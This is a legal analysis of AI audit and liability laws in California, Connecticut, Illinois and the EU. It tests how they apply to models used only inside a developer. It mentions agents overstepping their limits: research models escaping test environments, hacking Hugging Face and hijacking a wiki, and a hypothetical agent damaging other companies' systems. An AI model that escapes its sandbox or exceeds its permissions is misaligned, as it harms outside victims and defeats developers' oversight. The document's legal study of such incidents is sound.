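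The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the bill, as did consumer lawyers and children's advocates. The Chamber complained that terms such as "heightened care" were vague, while TechNet preferred to build on existing international standards bodies. Supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to Content Engine's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California*. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed the voluntary approach but urged caution about who would do the certifying.

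The Judiciary Committee approved the amended bill 10–0 and sent it to the Appropriations Committee, which considers costs. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), predicted potentially significant work for the state's Department of Justice and more complex trials, with each court day costing about $10,500. It also suggested that the presumption might encourage people to sue, which is odd because the presumption favored the defendant. On May 12, the committee placed the bill on its suspense file, a list of costly bills awaiting a decision. It held the bill in committee on May 23, according to Plural Policy's legislative history, and SB 813 made no further progress that year.

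## California's SB 813 as enacted in 2026: voluntary verification without a shield

SB 813 stalled in May 2025 and returned on January 5, 2026, when McNerney replaced its text again and dropped the presumption of reasonable care. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9. Under the new law, California will designate private auditors as independent verification organizations, or IVOs, if they can show expertise in assessing AI risks. Hiring an IVO is voluntary, and the only legal benefit to developers is that an audit can count as evidence in court.

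### How the bill changed during 2026

The January version replaced MROs with IVOs and put a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission in charge of them. An applicant would still have written its own plan for reducing AI risks. The Senate passed this version 31–7 on January 27, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

In June, McNerney assigned the commission to write two tiers of standards. Minimum compliance standards would have covered what an AI system needed to comply with state law, and advanced safety standards would have described systems that went well beyond it. IVOs would have specialized in the advanced tier, so a staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called them "effectively super-auditors". In early July, McNerney accepted a committee amendment on the use of audits as evidence.

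The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to handle standards for so many industries. On August 24, McNerney removed the commission and both tiers of standards, and gave the remaining work to the Government Operations Agency, which oversees the state's Department of Technology. Amendments two days later redefined a "covered AI audit". In the enacted text, the auditor assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" necessary for compliance with state law, rather than whether an AI system or model meets state law's minimum safety requirements. An auditor can therefore perform a covered audit without testing a model. The Assembly passed the bill 67–6 on August 30, and the Senate agreed to the changes with no votes against.

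### The auditor registry in AB 1405

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. The bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the same agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Both laws define a covered audit in the same words. AB 1405 sets minimum requirements for all covered auditors, while SB 813 lets the agency single out those with demonstrated expertise in assessing risk.

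A registered auditor must stay independent of the company it audits. It may not review its own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, held a job at the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. It must give the company a report on the scope, results and limits of the audit, including any material gaps in its access. Licensed accountants can meet most of these requirements by following their profession's rules.

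Neither law requires a company to have an audit. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) described the bill's 2025 version as dealing with audits conducted under other state statutes. The enacted definition is broader and can include an audit that a developer buys voluntarily, if it concerns controls that state law makes necessary.

SB 813 and AB 1405 do not fit together perfectly. SB 813 defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits. But another provision lets an IVO register with the agency without auditing compliance with state law. That provision probably allows for groups like METR, which study what models do rather than whether a company obeys a statute. If such a group never conducted a covered audit, it could apparently work as an IVO without joining the AB 1405 registry.

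SB 813 lets an IVO accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. That rule would probably have allowed METR's free credits from OpenAI. But a company that dislikes an IVO's conclusions can still hire a different IVO the next year.

### Unreleased models and the phrase "in operation"

SB 813 concerns the risks of "an AI system or model". The enacted text, reproduced by CalMatters, defines AI as broadly as the 2025 bill defined a model, with no size threshold and no requirement that the system be released, sold or deployed. All three versions in the worked timeline meet this definition. The enacted law is clearer about undeployed models than the 2025 bill, which defined developers by reference to models "deployed in the state".

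The phrase "in operation" could narrow the law, though in ordinary English it covers a model that staff use every day to write code. The phrase appears where the law tells the agency how to write its criteria for IVOs. The agency must consider whether an applicant can, for example, assess the risks of "an AI system or model in operation". The law also refers to companies that "deploy or operate" AI systems, so operating seems to differ from deploying. If "deploy" means release, "operate" is the natural word for internal use.

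However, the phrase comes from the June version, where it introduced a list of criteria about a system's intended purpose, the populations it affected and the need for "postdeployment review". Those criteria suggest a product already on the market. McNerney later removed them but kept the phrase, and a court could conclude that he did not mean to change what it covered. Using a model also differs from testing it. Checkpoint A was probably in operation from February, when staff started working with it. OpenAI's research model was less clearly in operation when it attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was only testing it.

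The broader reading is more convincing, but the choice between readings matters little, because the phrase affects which skills the agency must look for in an applicant, and nothing in the law stops an IVO from assessing a model that is not in operation. A narrow reading could still lead the agency to designate auditors who have only examined finished products and are not equipped to work inside a developer's research systems.

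The words "necessary for compliance with state law" are a more serious limit because they restrict covered audits to controls that some other law requires. SB 53 requires the largest developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use, so an audit of those controls would qualify, but an audit of whether agents could damage one outside company's systems might not. A developer could argue that the second audit also qualifies because state law requires everyone to use ordinary care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cited that rule in its 2025 analysis, and the rule extends to how people manage their own property. But this argument would make the definition nearly meaningless, because almost every safety measure would then count as necessary for compliance.

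### What an IVO may examine

IVOs have no right of access and see only what the developer agrees to show them, so a developer can keep Checkpoint A or Variant C private by leaving them out of the contract. AB 1405 does not change this. A registered auditor must record the gaps in its access, but the report goes to the company that withheld the information. The state does not automatically receive a copy, and nobody has to publish the report.

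An IVO's annual report to the agency and the legislature summarizes the IVO's methods and any changes in its governance, its funding or the information in its application. The report does not have to include findings about any model. Even the MROs in the 2025 bill would have had to report aggregated information on models' capabilities.

At least one developer had asked for more than SB 813 provides. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, Anthropic proposed a framework in June 2026 that would make independent evaluators compulsory and give them an unredacted risk report, access to the developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions. The "most capable" test would help cover internal use because a developer's strongest model is often unreleased.

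### An audit as evidence

A single sentence replaces the 2025 shield. In a lawsuit alleging that a defendant's "development, modification, or use" of an AI system or model caused harm, the fact that an audit followed "a standard identified under this chapter" is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the action.

A developer that runs agents on its own servers is using a model in the plain sense of "use". A plaintiff who wanted to keep an audit out of the case might argue that the three nouns describe a supply chain, in which one company develops a model, another modifies it and a customer uses it, so that "use" refers only to the customer. That argument would make little difference, because a developer sued over its own unreleased model also developed that model. "Development" should also cover harm during tests, so the rule could apply to an incident like the one at Hugging Face even if nobody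 was using the model for actual work.

The rule is much weaker than the March 2025 defense, and also weaker than the May 2025 presumption, because the plaintiff has nothing to overcome. The jury hears about the audit and decides how much weight to give it. Courts could already consider such evidence, so the rule may do no more than settle arguments about relevance. A judge can presumably still exclude an audit that would mislead the jury.

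In other respects the rule is broader than the shield. It covers harm of any kind, including the copying of private data, and applies to suits by public as well as private plaintiffs. A developer could try to use it in a suit like the one Attorney General Bonta brought against OpenAI, if an audit under an identified standard existed. The auditor does not have to be an IVO, because the sentence refers to "an audit" rather than a covered audit. A company might even offer an audit by its own staff, though a jury would have good reason to discount it.

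The audit also does not have to concern the model that caused the harm. The July version required an audit "on the system or model", but McNerney removed those words on August 24. The change avoids disputes that the 2025 bill would have produced over whether two checkpoints were the same model. It also lets a developer introduce an audit of its general controls when nobody outside the company has examined the model in question.

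The evidence can help either side. The sentence mentions an audit without requiring a favorable result, so a victim can point to an audit that found serious problems. If the developer didn't fix them, the audit would be some of the victim's best evidence of carelessness.

### AB 316 and the defense of autonomy

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology invokes California's AB 316 against OpenAI to rule out the defense that an AI acted autonomously. AB 316 covers defendants that developed, modified or used AI. SB 813 uses nearly the same words, and neither law requires that the AI was released.

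Under AB 316, a plaintiff must still prove carelessness and causation, and the developer may still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else shares the blame. The developer may not argue that the agent decided to act by itself, but it can sometimes use the same facts to argue that no reasonable developer would have expected an agent to act that way.

A developer that can't blame its agent has to defend its own conduct, so an audit of how it limits and monitors agents becomes more useful to it as evidence. An audit can also defeat the developer's argument that a harm was unforeseeable. If an auditor warned in June that agents could reach the internet, the developer will struggle to claim in October that nobody could have expected it.

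### The worked timeline under the enacted law

Suppose the agency has identified a standard and the outside assessor follows it in June. Neither the start of internal use in February, nor the release in July, nor the switch to Variant C in August triggers a duty under SB 813.

The company that suffers the April damage can sue in negligence, and AB 316 prevents the developer from blaming the agent. The developer may offer the June audit as evidence, because the rule doesn't require an audit to come before the harm. The jury will learn little about Checkpoint A from the audit if the assessor tested only Checkpoint B, but the audit could matter a great deal if the assessor examined the permissions the developer gives all its agents and those had not changed since February. The audit might also help the victim, who would first have to obtain the report through the court.

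In the October case, whether Variant C still counts as the same model as Checkpoint B matters much less than it would have under the 2025 bill. A jury can consider how much the further training changed the model and whether the old safeguards still suited it. The developer could strengthen its position by having Variant C audited in August, but the victim keeps its claim either way.

This is better for victims, but it gives developers only a modest reason to let anyone examine an internal model. An audit could give them helpful evidence for a lawsuit that may never come, but it could also create an unfavorable record that they would then have to act on.

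### The dispute over "identified" standards

The day after the August 24 amendments, the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wrote to McNerney to oppose the bill. It welcomed the removal of the commission but objected that the evidence rule depends on an undefined term. The bill did not expressly assign anyone to decide which standards count as "identified", set no formal process for deciding, and gave courts no test for whether a standard fits the AI system and the harm in a particular case. The August 26 amendments did not change that wording.

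The objection is sound. When the agency writes its criteria for IVOs, it must "identify and consider" existing standards from sources that include AI developers. Read broadly, the law could treat any standard the agency considers as an identified one, perhaps even one written by a developer. On a narrower reading, only standards that emerge from the agency's working groups count, because those groups advise on the "identification of standards". The July text avoided the problem by requiring the commission to publish each standard, with its date and the type of AI system it applied to. The enacted law requires the agency to publish "requirements or criteria", but that provision does not mention standards.

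The Business Software Alliance also argued that the rule could make voluntary audits compulsory in practice, since companies might buy them to prepare for lawsuits. It asked for a provision that the lack of an audit could not by itself establish negligence. The law provides only that failure to comply with a standard does not "solely" create liability, which leaves a plaintiff free to cite the failure alongside other evidence. For internal use, the pressure to get audited may be desirable, because it is one of the few reasons a developer would have to invite an auditor in before release.

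The group also objected that California was creating a class of official assessors before deciding which uses of AI needed independent assessment, and that applicants would not need a minimum amount of experience or accreditation from a recognized body. The group preferred companies' own risk management programs and impact assessments. Those may be adequate for ordinary business software, but they would leave the developer as the only judge of a model that nobody else can see.

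Supporters thought the order was right. Staff of the Assembly committee noted that California had repeatedly considered requiring AI audits without doing so, and concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who could conduct audits and by what standards. The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, argued that experts should keep technical requirements up to date, because requirements written into a statute could be obsolete before they took effect. But it was praising the commission, which the final law does not have. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office presented the law as a flexible, voluntary framework and as California's answer to inaction in Washington. That is a fair description of a first step, since the law creates a supply of qualified assessors but does little to create demand for them.

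### What the agency must decide by 2028

By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency must decide what applicants have to submit, how it will judge them, and how it will suspend or remove an IVO. The removal procedures must consider misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity, among other things. Cybersecurity is especially important for internal models because an IVO holding an unreleased model's records or weights would be an attractive target for thieves. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the legislature.

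The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so in early December 2026 the agency did not yet have to begin. It is unclear whether the agency has started to prepare. The law sets no deadline for designating the first IVO, and an IVO's first annual report comes at least 12 months after its designation. If the agency takes all the time it has, the legislature may not receive a report before 2029.

The agency could make the law more useful for internal models without new legislation. It could require applicants to show that they can work securely inside a developer's systems, and state that "in operation" includes use by staff and agents. It could also publish a list of identified standards, which would answer much of the software group's objection.

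### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut's governor signed a pilot program for IVOs on June 2, according to LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026), before McNerney's office called SB 813 the first framework of its kind in the nation. According to an official analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), the state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs, and each applicant proposes which harms it will address, what level of risk is acceptable and how it will measure whether a model stays within that level. The program takes effect in October 2027 and ends in March 2031.

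Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, describes the program as a way for companies to have their "AI products" verified. But the official analysis consistently refers to "AI models" and mentions no requirement that a model be on sale or available to the public. On that description, a developer could seek verification for a model that only its staff use. It might not want to, because participation must be transparent to the public and the developer may prefer not to reveal that the model exists.

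Connecticut deals more directly with changes to a model than California does. An IVO must have procedures for reassessing a verified model after a material change, including a change to its training data, intended use or deployment context. If an IVO had verified Checkpoint B in June, the further training that produced Variant C would probably require a reassessment. Moving B from a public product to internal research might require one too, even if the weights stayed the same.

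The legal benefit is again a rule of evidence, but with tighter limits. Verification is admissible only when a private party sues over injury or property damage, and only if the case concerns a risk the verification covered. A company can't use the verification if the company acted recklessly, materially misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required.

| | SB 813, March 2025 | SB 813, May 2025 | SB 813 as enacted | Connecticut pilot |
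|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in court | Complete defense, except for intentional misconduct | Presumption of reasonable care | Audit is relevant evidence | Verification is admissible evidence |
| Harms | Injury and property damage | Injury and property damage | Any harm | Injury and property damage |
| Required link to the case | Certificate for the model in question | Certificate for the model in question | None stated, beyond an identified standard | A risk within the scope of the verification |
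| Suits by the state for penalties | No protection | No protection | Rule may apply | Verification is not admissible |

Because Connecticut excludes state enforcement suits, its attorney general would not have to rebut a company's certificate in court. IVOs must also share data with him and send him an annual report in a form he prescribes. He could use that form to ask which internal models the IVOs had examined, but he would learn only about developers that had chosen to take part.

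## Illinois SB 3444: immunity for publishing safety documents

The California and Connecticut laws let a developer use an outside assessment as evidence in court. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would give developers a much bigger benefit without requiring an outside assessment. Under the bill, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced on February 4, 2026, a developer that publishes two safety documents would not be liable for the worst harms its models cause, unless it acted intentionally or recklessly. The bill never reached a vote, but it is relevant here because it would protect developers of all frontier models on conditions that only make sense for released ones.

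### What the shield covers

The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), limits the immunity to "critical harms". A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights, that a frontier model causes or materially enables. The harm must also result either from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct by the model with "no meaningful human intervention" that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or negligence if a human did it.

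An agent that breaks into other companies' computers would usually fall under the provision on autonomous crime, but a court would have to decide what state of mind to attribute to the agent. Anthropic's models tended to treat the real internet as a simulation, and a human who honestly believed that might lack the intent that many hacking offenses require. Without a crime there would be no critical harm, and therefore no immunity, so a developer seeking immunity would have to argue that its own agent's conduct was criminal.

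Below the bill's harm threshold, ordinary negligence law applies, so a developer whose agent injured 99 people could owe damages to all of them, while one whose agent injured 100 could owe nothing. A defendant facing $900 million in property claims would therefore have an incentive to show another $100 million in damage. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require the harm in a catastrophic risk to come from a single incident, but SB 3444 has no such requirement. If a court added up the losses from many separate break-ins, victims with modest claims could lose them because the total crossed the threshold.

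Above the threshold, the immunity is broad. Carelessness would not make the developer liable, however much harm it caused. The bill does not limit the protection to private lawsuits, so it might also block a suit by the state over the same harm. The immunity is narrower geographically, since an Illinois statute would mainly help a developer in cases that Illinois law governs.

### Two documents and a release

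To qualify, a developer must have published a safety and security protocol and followed it "prior to the release of the frontier model". It must also have published a transparency report "at the time of the frontier model's release". The protocol is a high-level summary of how the developer tests for critical harms, what results would cause it to act, how it reduces the risks and how it protects its models from theft. The transparency report identifies the model and summarizes the test results. Nobody outside the developer has to check either document, and the developer may redact trade secrets. The protocol must cover "whether and how" the developer uses outside assessors, so a statement that it uses none would apparently be enough.

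The bill's definitions, by contrast, do not depend on whether a model has been released. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. A developer is anyone who has trained such a model or "initiated the training". All three versions in the worked timeline are therefore frontier models. The protocol must also describe how the company secures "unreleased frontier model weights", so the drafters evidently had unreleased models in mind.

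The bill does not define "release". Another provision refers to models that a developer has "publicly released", which suggests that plain "release" is wider and could include a launch to selected partners, such as Anthropic's launch of Mythos Preview. A developer might also argue that making a model available to its own staff is an internal release. But the provision on unreleased weights requires protection against "internal or external parties", which implies that a model can be unreleased while insiders have access to it.

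#### Harm before release

Suppose a model causes a critical harm while only staff are using it, and the developer releases it three months later. A court could hold that the immunity must exist when the harm occurs. The victims would then keep their claims, because the developer had not yet published a transparency report. That reading fits a bargain in which the public receives information before the developer receives protection.

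But the bill contains no such rule. The 2025 versions of SB 813 required a certificate that was in force at the time of the injury, whereas SB 3444 measures compliance at release. A large lawsuit takes years. On this reading, a company facing a billion-dollar claim could use that time to release the model that caused the damage, then obtain immunity by showing that it had followed its protocol before release and published its report on the release day. Courts tend to read immunities narrowly and would have good reason to reject that result, though the wording permits it.

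Read literally, the protocol condition requires the developer to follow its protocol only before release. The developer could abandon the protocol after release and keep its immunity, but if it breached the protocol during months of internal use, it could lose immunity for everything the model did later. That risk is the bill's only real incentive for care with internal models, and its strength depends on what the developer chooses to promise about internal use when it writes the protocol.

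#### Models that are never released

The most natural reading is that a developer has no immunity for a model that never leaves the company, because there is no release and no report. The developer could reply that everything it did was "prior to" a release that never came, and that its report was never due. This argument works for the protocol but not for the report, because the condition is that the developer published a report, whether or not one was due.

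OpenAI's explanation of its support for the bill also favors this reading. A spokesperson said the approach reduced serious risks while letting the technology "get into the hands of the people and businesses" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Immunity for a model used only inside its developer does little to spread the technology in this way. A supporter's statement is weak evidence of what legislators meant, but no statement of purpose in the bill contradicts this reading.

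### The exception for similar models

A developer can keep its immunity without publishing a protocol or report if it "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risks of critical harm between the model and one it has already evaluated. The immunity still does not apply if the developer acted intentionally or recklessly.

The exception was probably meant to spare developers new paperwork for every minor update. But it requires only that the earlier model was "evaluated by the developer", not that it was released or that anyone else tested it. A developer could therefore evaluate one internal model, train a similar one from it, and have immunity for the second without publishing anything about either.

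The earlier model must have been evaluated "in a manner substantially similar to this Act". This standard is hard to apply because the bill prescribes no method of evaluation. It might require the developer to have tested the earlier model under a protocol with the required contents. A stricter court might also require the developer to have published the results, but "evaluated" is an odd word for publication.

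Variant C could benefit from the exception because the developer had already tested its parent, Checkpoint B. If the further training only taught C the company's coding conventions, the developer could reasonably expect no material difference from B. If the training made C much better at finding software flaws, or removed its safeguards, the exception should not apply. Wider permissions might raise the risk of critical harm even if the weights were identical, although a developer would argue that permissions are part of the surrounding software, not the model.

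The test is what the developer could reasonably foresee, so a victim could not defeat the immunity just by showing that C caused a disaster and B never did. The victim would need to show that the developer had reason to expect the difference, and the best evidence would be in the developer's own training records. A developer that never tested C might even be in a stronger legal position than one that tested it and found something worrying, at least until its failure to test became reckless.

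Small changes can also accumulate. If the developer evaluates each new version, it can compare the next version with that one instead of with B. The word "any" in "any material difference" makes the test for each version strict, but nothing limits the number of versions, so ten immaterial differences in a row could produce a model very unlike the last one that anyone outside the company had read about.

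### The April and October harms

SB 3444 would not affect the victims' negligence claims in the timeline, because neither harm comes near 100 casualties or $1 billion.

To see how the shield works, suppose instead that each agent crippled a large cloud provider and caused $2 billion of damage through conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. Suppose also the developer had followed a suitable protocol since before February and published its report on Checkpoint B in July.

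| Harm | On the original facts | With $2 billion of damage |
|---|---|---|
| April, Checkpoint A | Ordinary negligence claim | Probably no immunity, unless the July release protects the developer retroactively and A and B count as one model |
| October, Variant C, little changed from B | Ordinary negligence claim | Immunity under the exception for similar models |
| October, Variant C, foreseeably more dangerous than B | Ordinary negligence claim | No immunity, because C has no release and no report |

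The exception would apply to Checkpoint A only if A resembled an older model that the developer had already evaluated, since the June tests of B came too late. Frontier developers usually train a new model to be more capable than the last one, so the exception would rarely apply during the first months of a new model's internal use.

### Shortcuts that do not depend on release

The table assumes that the developer relies on its own publications. The bill has two other routes, for developers that have an agreement with a federal agency or have accepted certain EU requirements. In either case, a developer that has "produced" a protocol of the right kind is "deemed to have complied" with the main conditions. Neither route refers to the release of the model, so both could give immunity for A and for any version of C. The word "produced" suggests that the protocol could stay private.

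A developer might also rely on the word "deemed" to excuse recklessness. In theory an agreement could do this, because the same subsection contains the rule against intentional or reckless harm. A court would be unlikely to accept the argument, because publishing is a duty that a company complies with, while signing an agreement is no substitute for avoiding recklessness.

#### An agreement with a federal agency

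The agreement must let the agency access "the developer's frontier models" for research and evaluation. Because the bill defines frontier models by computing or cost, this naturally includes unreleased ones. The agreement must also allow the government to release information about evaluations of models "that have been publicly released", a limit that would be unnecessary if the agency could examine only public models.

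The agreement is the bill's best feature for oversight of internal use, since it could let a government agency examine Checkpoint A or Variant C before anything went wrong. But the agreement only has to enable access, which the agency need not use, and the bill sets no deadline for telling the agency about a new model. The bill is also unclear about whether the agreement must cover all of the developer's frontier models. Several developers already have testing agreements with the federal government, and how much the agency saw would depend on their terms.

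Illinois would learn very little. The developer would certify to the state's attorney general that it had a suitable agreement. A materially false certification would violate the act, but the bill specifies no penalty for one. If a federal evaluation found an unreleased model dangerous, the bill would not require anyone to tell the attorney general or the public.

#### Compliance with another state's law

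The bill also treats a developer as compliant if it complies with another state's "substantially similar" safety framework. Because the bill imposes few duties of its own, this provision probably concerns the conditions for immunity. It could matter a great deal for internal use because California's SB 53 requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. A company that did so might have claimed immunity in Illinois for a model it never released. This route at least requires the developer to comply with the other state's framework rather than only provide a signature.

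#### EU requirements

A developer can take the European route by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security rules under Article 56 of its AI Act. Article 56 provides for codes of practice, and the code for general-purpose models has a safety and security chapter. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Both could therefore have claimed the Illinois immunity almost as soon as the bill took effect, if they also had a suitable protocol.

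The bill requires only that the developer agree to be bound, so a company that signed the code and then broke it would still seem to qualify. The bill also does not require that EU law apply to the model that caused the harm. A developer could therefore tell EU regulators that the AI Act does not cover its internal model, while arguing in an Illinois court that its EU commitments protect it from liability for the same model.

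### Does EU law reach unreleased models?

The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. The European Commission told Soares that these duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". If that is right, they cover Checkpoint A long before the July release. They would probably also cover Variant C, if it counts as a version of the model that the developer put on the market.

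The text of the act is less clear. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, reviews the arguments on both sides and concludes that whether it covers internal deployment is an open question. The act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. It also applies when a provider puts an AI system (software built around a model) into service, which can include the provider's own use of the system in the EU. A coding agent that staff use in Dublin might therefore be covered. Pistillo also considers whether the act could apply based on where people use a system's output, which could cover work done in San Francisco. But the duties on systemic risk apply to models, so a developer could accept that its internal agent is a covered system and still deny that it has those duties.

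Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This might cover a pure research prototype, but it fits poorly if the model also writes code for commercial products. Even without that use, a company's work on its next product may not count as "scientific".

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system enters service. This exclusion fits OpenAI's cyberattack tests well but Checkpoint A less well, because staff are using A for their daily work rather than testing it. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A regulator might argue that an agent on the open internet is in real-world conditions, though the act uses that phrase for planned trials, not escapes.

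Both sides can also cite the act's preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding. Recital 97 would exempt models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It then adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, and then exempts models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market.

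The code of practice comes closer to addressing internal use. Pistillo finds that its safety chapter, which lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, hints at internal deployment for AI research. Signatories must also report serious incidents, within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach and within 15 days of learning of serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, adds in a summary of the code that companies must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports go to regulators, so a victim might never see them.

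The Commission appears to think that reporting duties can apply during testing. Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had failed to submit a required report about a May incident in which its models left a test environment. OpenAI did report another incident, in which its agents took over a dormant website, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. That report does not settle the legal question, since a cautious company may file one without accepting that the law requires it.

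### The Commission's inquiries in 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organizations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, says the AI Office had sent both companies formal requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

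Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included one about internal practice, namely whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The European Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific advisers on October 9 to discuss loss-of-control incidents and AI systems that improve themselves.

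Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting it into service. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the act during testing, but said it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

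Scannell's argument about escapes is more convincing than the official's. An escape can harm people in the EU without amounting to a commercial launch there, and the official did not explain how an escape would become a launch. The official's approach would also apply the law too late, because a duty to assess risks is of little use if it begins after the agent has escaped. That approach is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own statement that the duties start with the large pre-training run.

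Other arguments may serve the Commission better. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Such a failure would follow from duties that cover the model's whole life. The Commission could also focus on GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model that played a smaller part in the Hugging Face intrusion. If OpenAI had already put that model on the EU market, the Commission could bring a case about it without deciding whether the act covers the unreleased research model.

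If the act does apply, the Commission can demand far more than METR received at OpenAI. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, the Commission's access to a model may include its weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity. In urgent cases it can order temporary measures before opening formal proceedings, such as keeping a model off the market. That measure would have no effect on Variant C, which the developer never intends to sell, but the regulation gives it only as an example.

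The Commission had not opened formal proceedings as of December 6. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reported that it could do so in December or January, and that a spokesperson said it was still assessing the companies' replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual sales. A court might eventually have to rule on the research exclusions, and the ruling would affect every developer that uses powerful models internally and sells others in Europe.

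### Support, opposition and the bill's fate

A Wired report in April 2026 made OpenAI's support for SB 3444 widely known. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes Wired's description of this support as a shift in strategy, because OpenAI had until then mostly opposed bills that could make AI developers liable. OpenAI told Munis that it would keep working with states in the absence of federal legislation and that it hoped their laws would inform a national framework. OpenAI later disavowed the liability shield.

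Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of US state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This overstates the bill's reach, since developers would still be liable for smaller harms and for harms they caused recklessly or intentionally. But victims of an accidental catastrophe would most likely sue for negligence, and the bill would remove that claim.

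Anthropic backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety plans and would set up a system for reporting incidents. According to Munis, the bill defines catastrophic risk to include harm from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Those words cover internal use much more clearly than anything in SB 3444.

Legal scholars objected mainly to granting developers immunity for publishing documents. Anat Lior, of Drexel University, told Munis that the law on highly dangerous activities typically ignores the defendant's state of mind, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness set the bar "very low" for developers. Gabriel Weil, of Touro University, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would receive near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement.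 The objection is even stronger for internal models, because the exception for similar models might excuse the developer from publishing the documents at all.

Scott Wisor, of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, gave the bill a slim chance of passing and cited a poll in which 90% of Illinois respondents opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll question was apparently broader than the bill, which exempts developers from only some liability. The bill stalled, as he predicted. The Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that it went to a Senate subcommittee on AI and social media in February. The Senate extended the deadline for action several times, but no committee voted on the bill. It went back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 and could in theory be revived until the current legislature's term ends in January 2027. Illinois instead enacted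 SB 315, which requires the largest developers to undergo audits.

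## California's SB 53: duties that cover internal use

Under Illinois's SB 3444, developers could gain immunity by complying with another state's safety framework, among other ways. California already had such a framework in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, and which took effect in January 2026. SB 53 requires the largest developers to plan for dangers from models that only they use, and to tell the state about some of those dangers. New York later adopted much the same text in its amended RAISE Act, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

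SB 53 does not protect developers from lawsuits in return for complying. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the new duties add to those in other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". A developer can therefore comply with every provision and still lose a negligence case. It may tell the jury that it complied, but the act gives that evidence no special weight.

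A violation of SB 53 might help a victim who sues the developer. Under California's rules of evidence, a court presumes negligence if the defendant broke a statute, the violation caused the kind of harm the statute is meant to prevent, and the victim is someone it is meant to protect. SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes, so this presumption would probably not help the company whose systems are damaged in April in the worked timeline. That company could still try to show the jury that the developer broke its own published safety rules.

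### What triggers each duty

| Duty | Trigger | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework and follow it | Training a frontier model, or starting to | Large developers |
| Publish a transparency report | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments | Assessing catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers |
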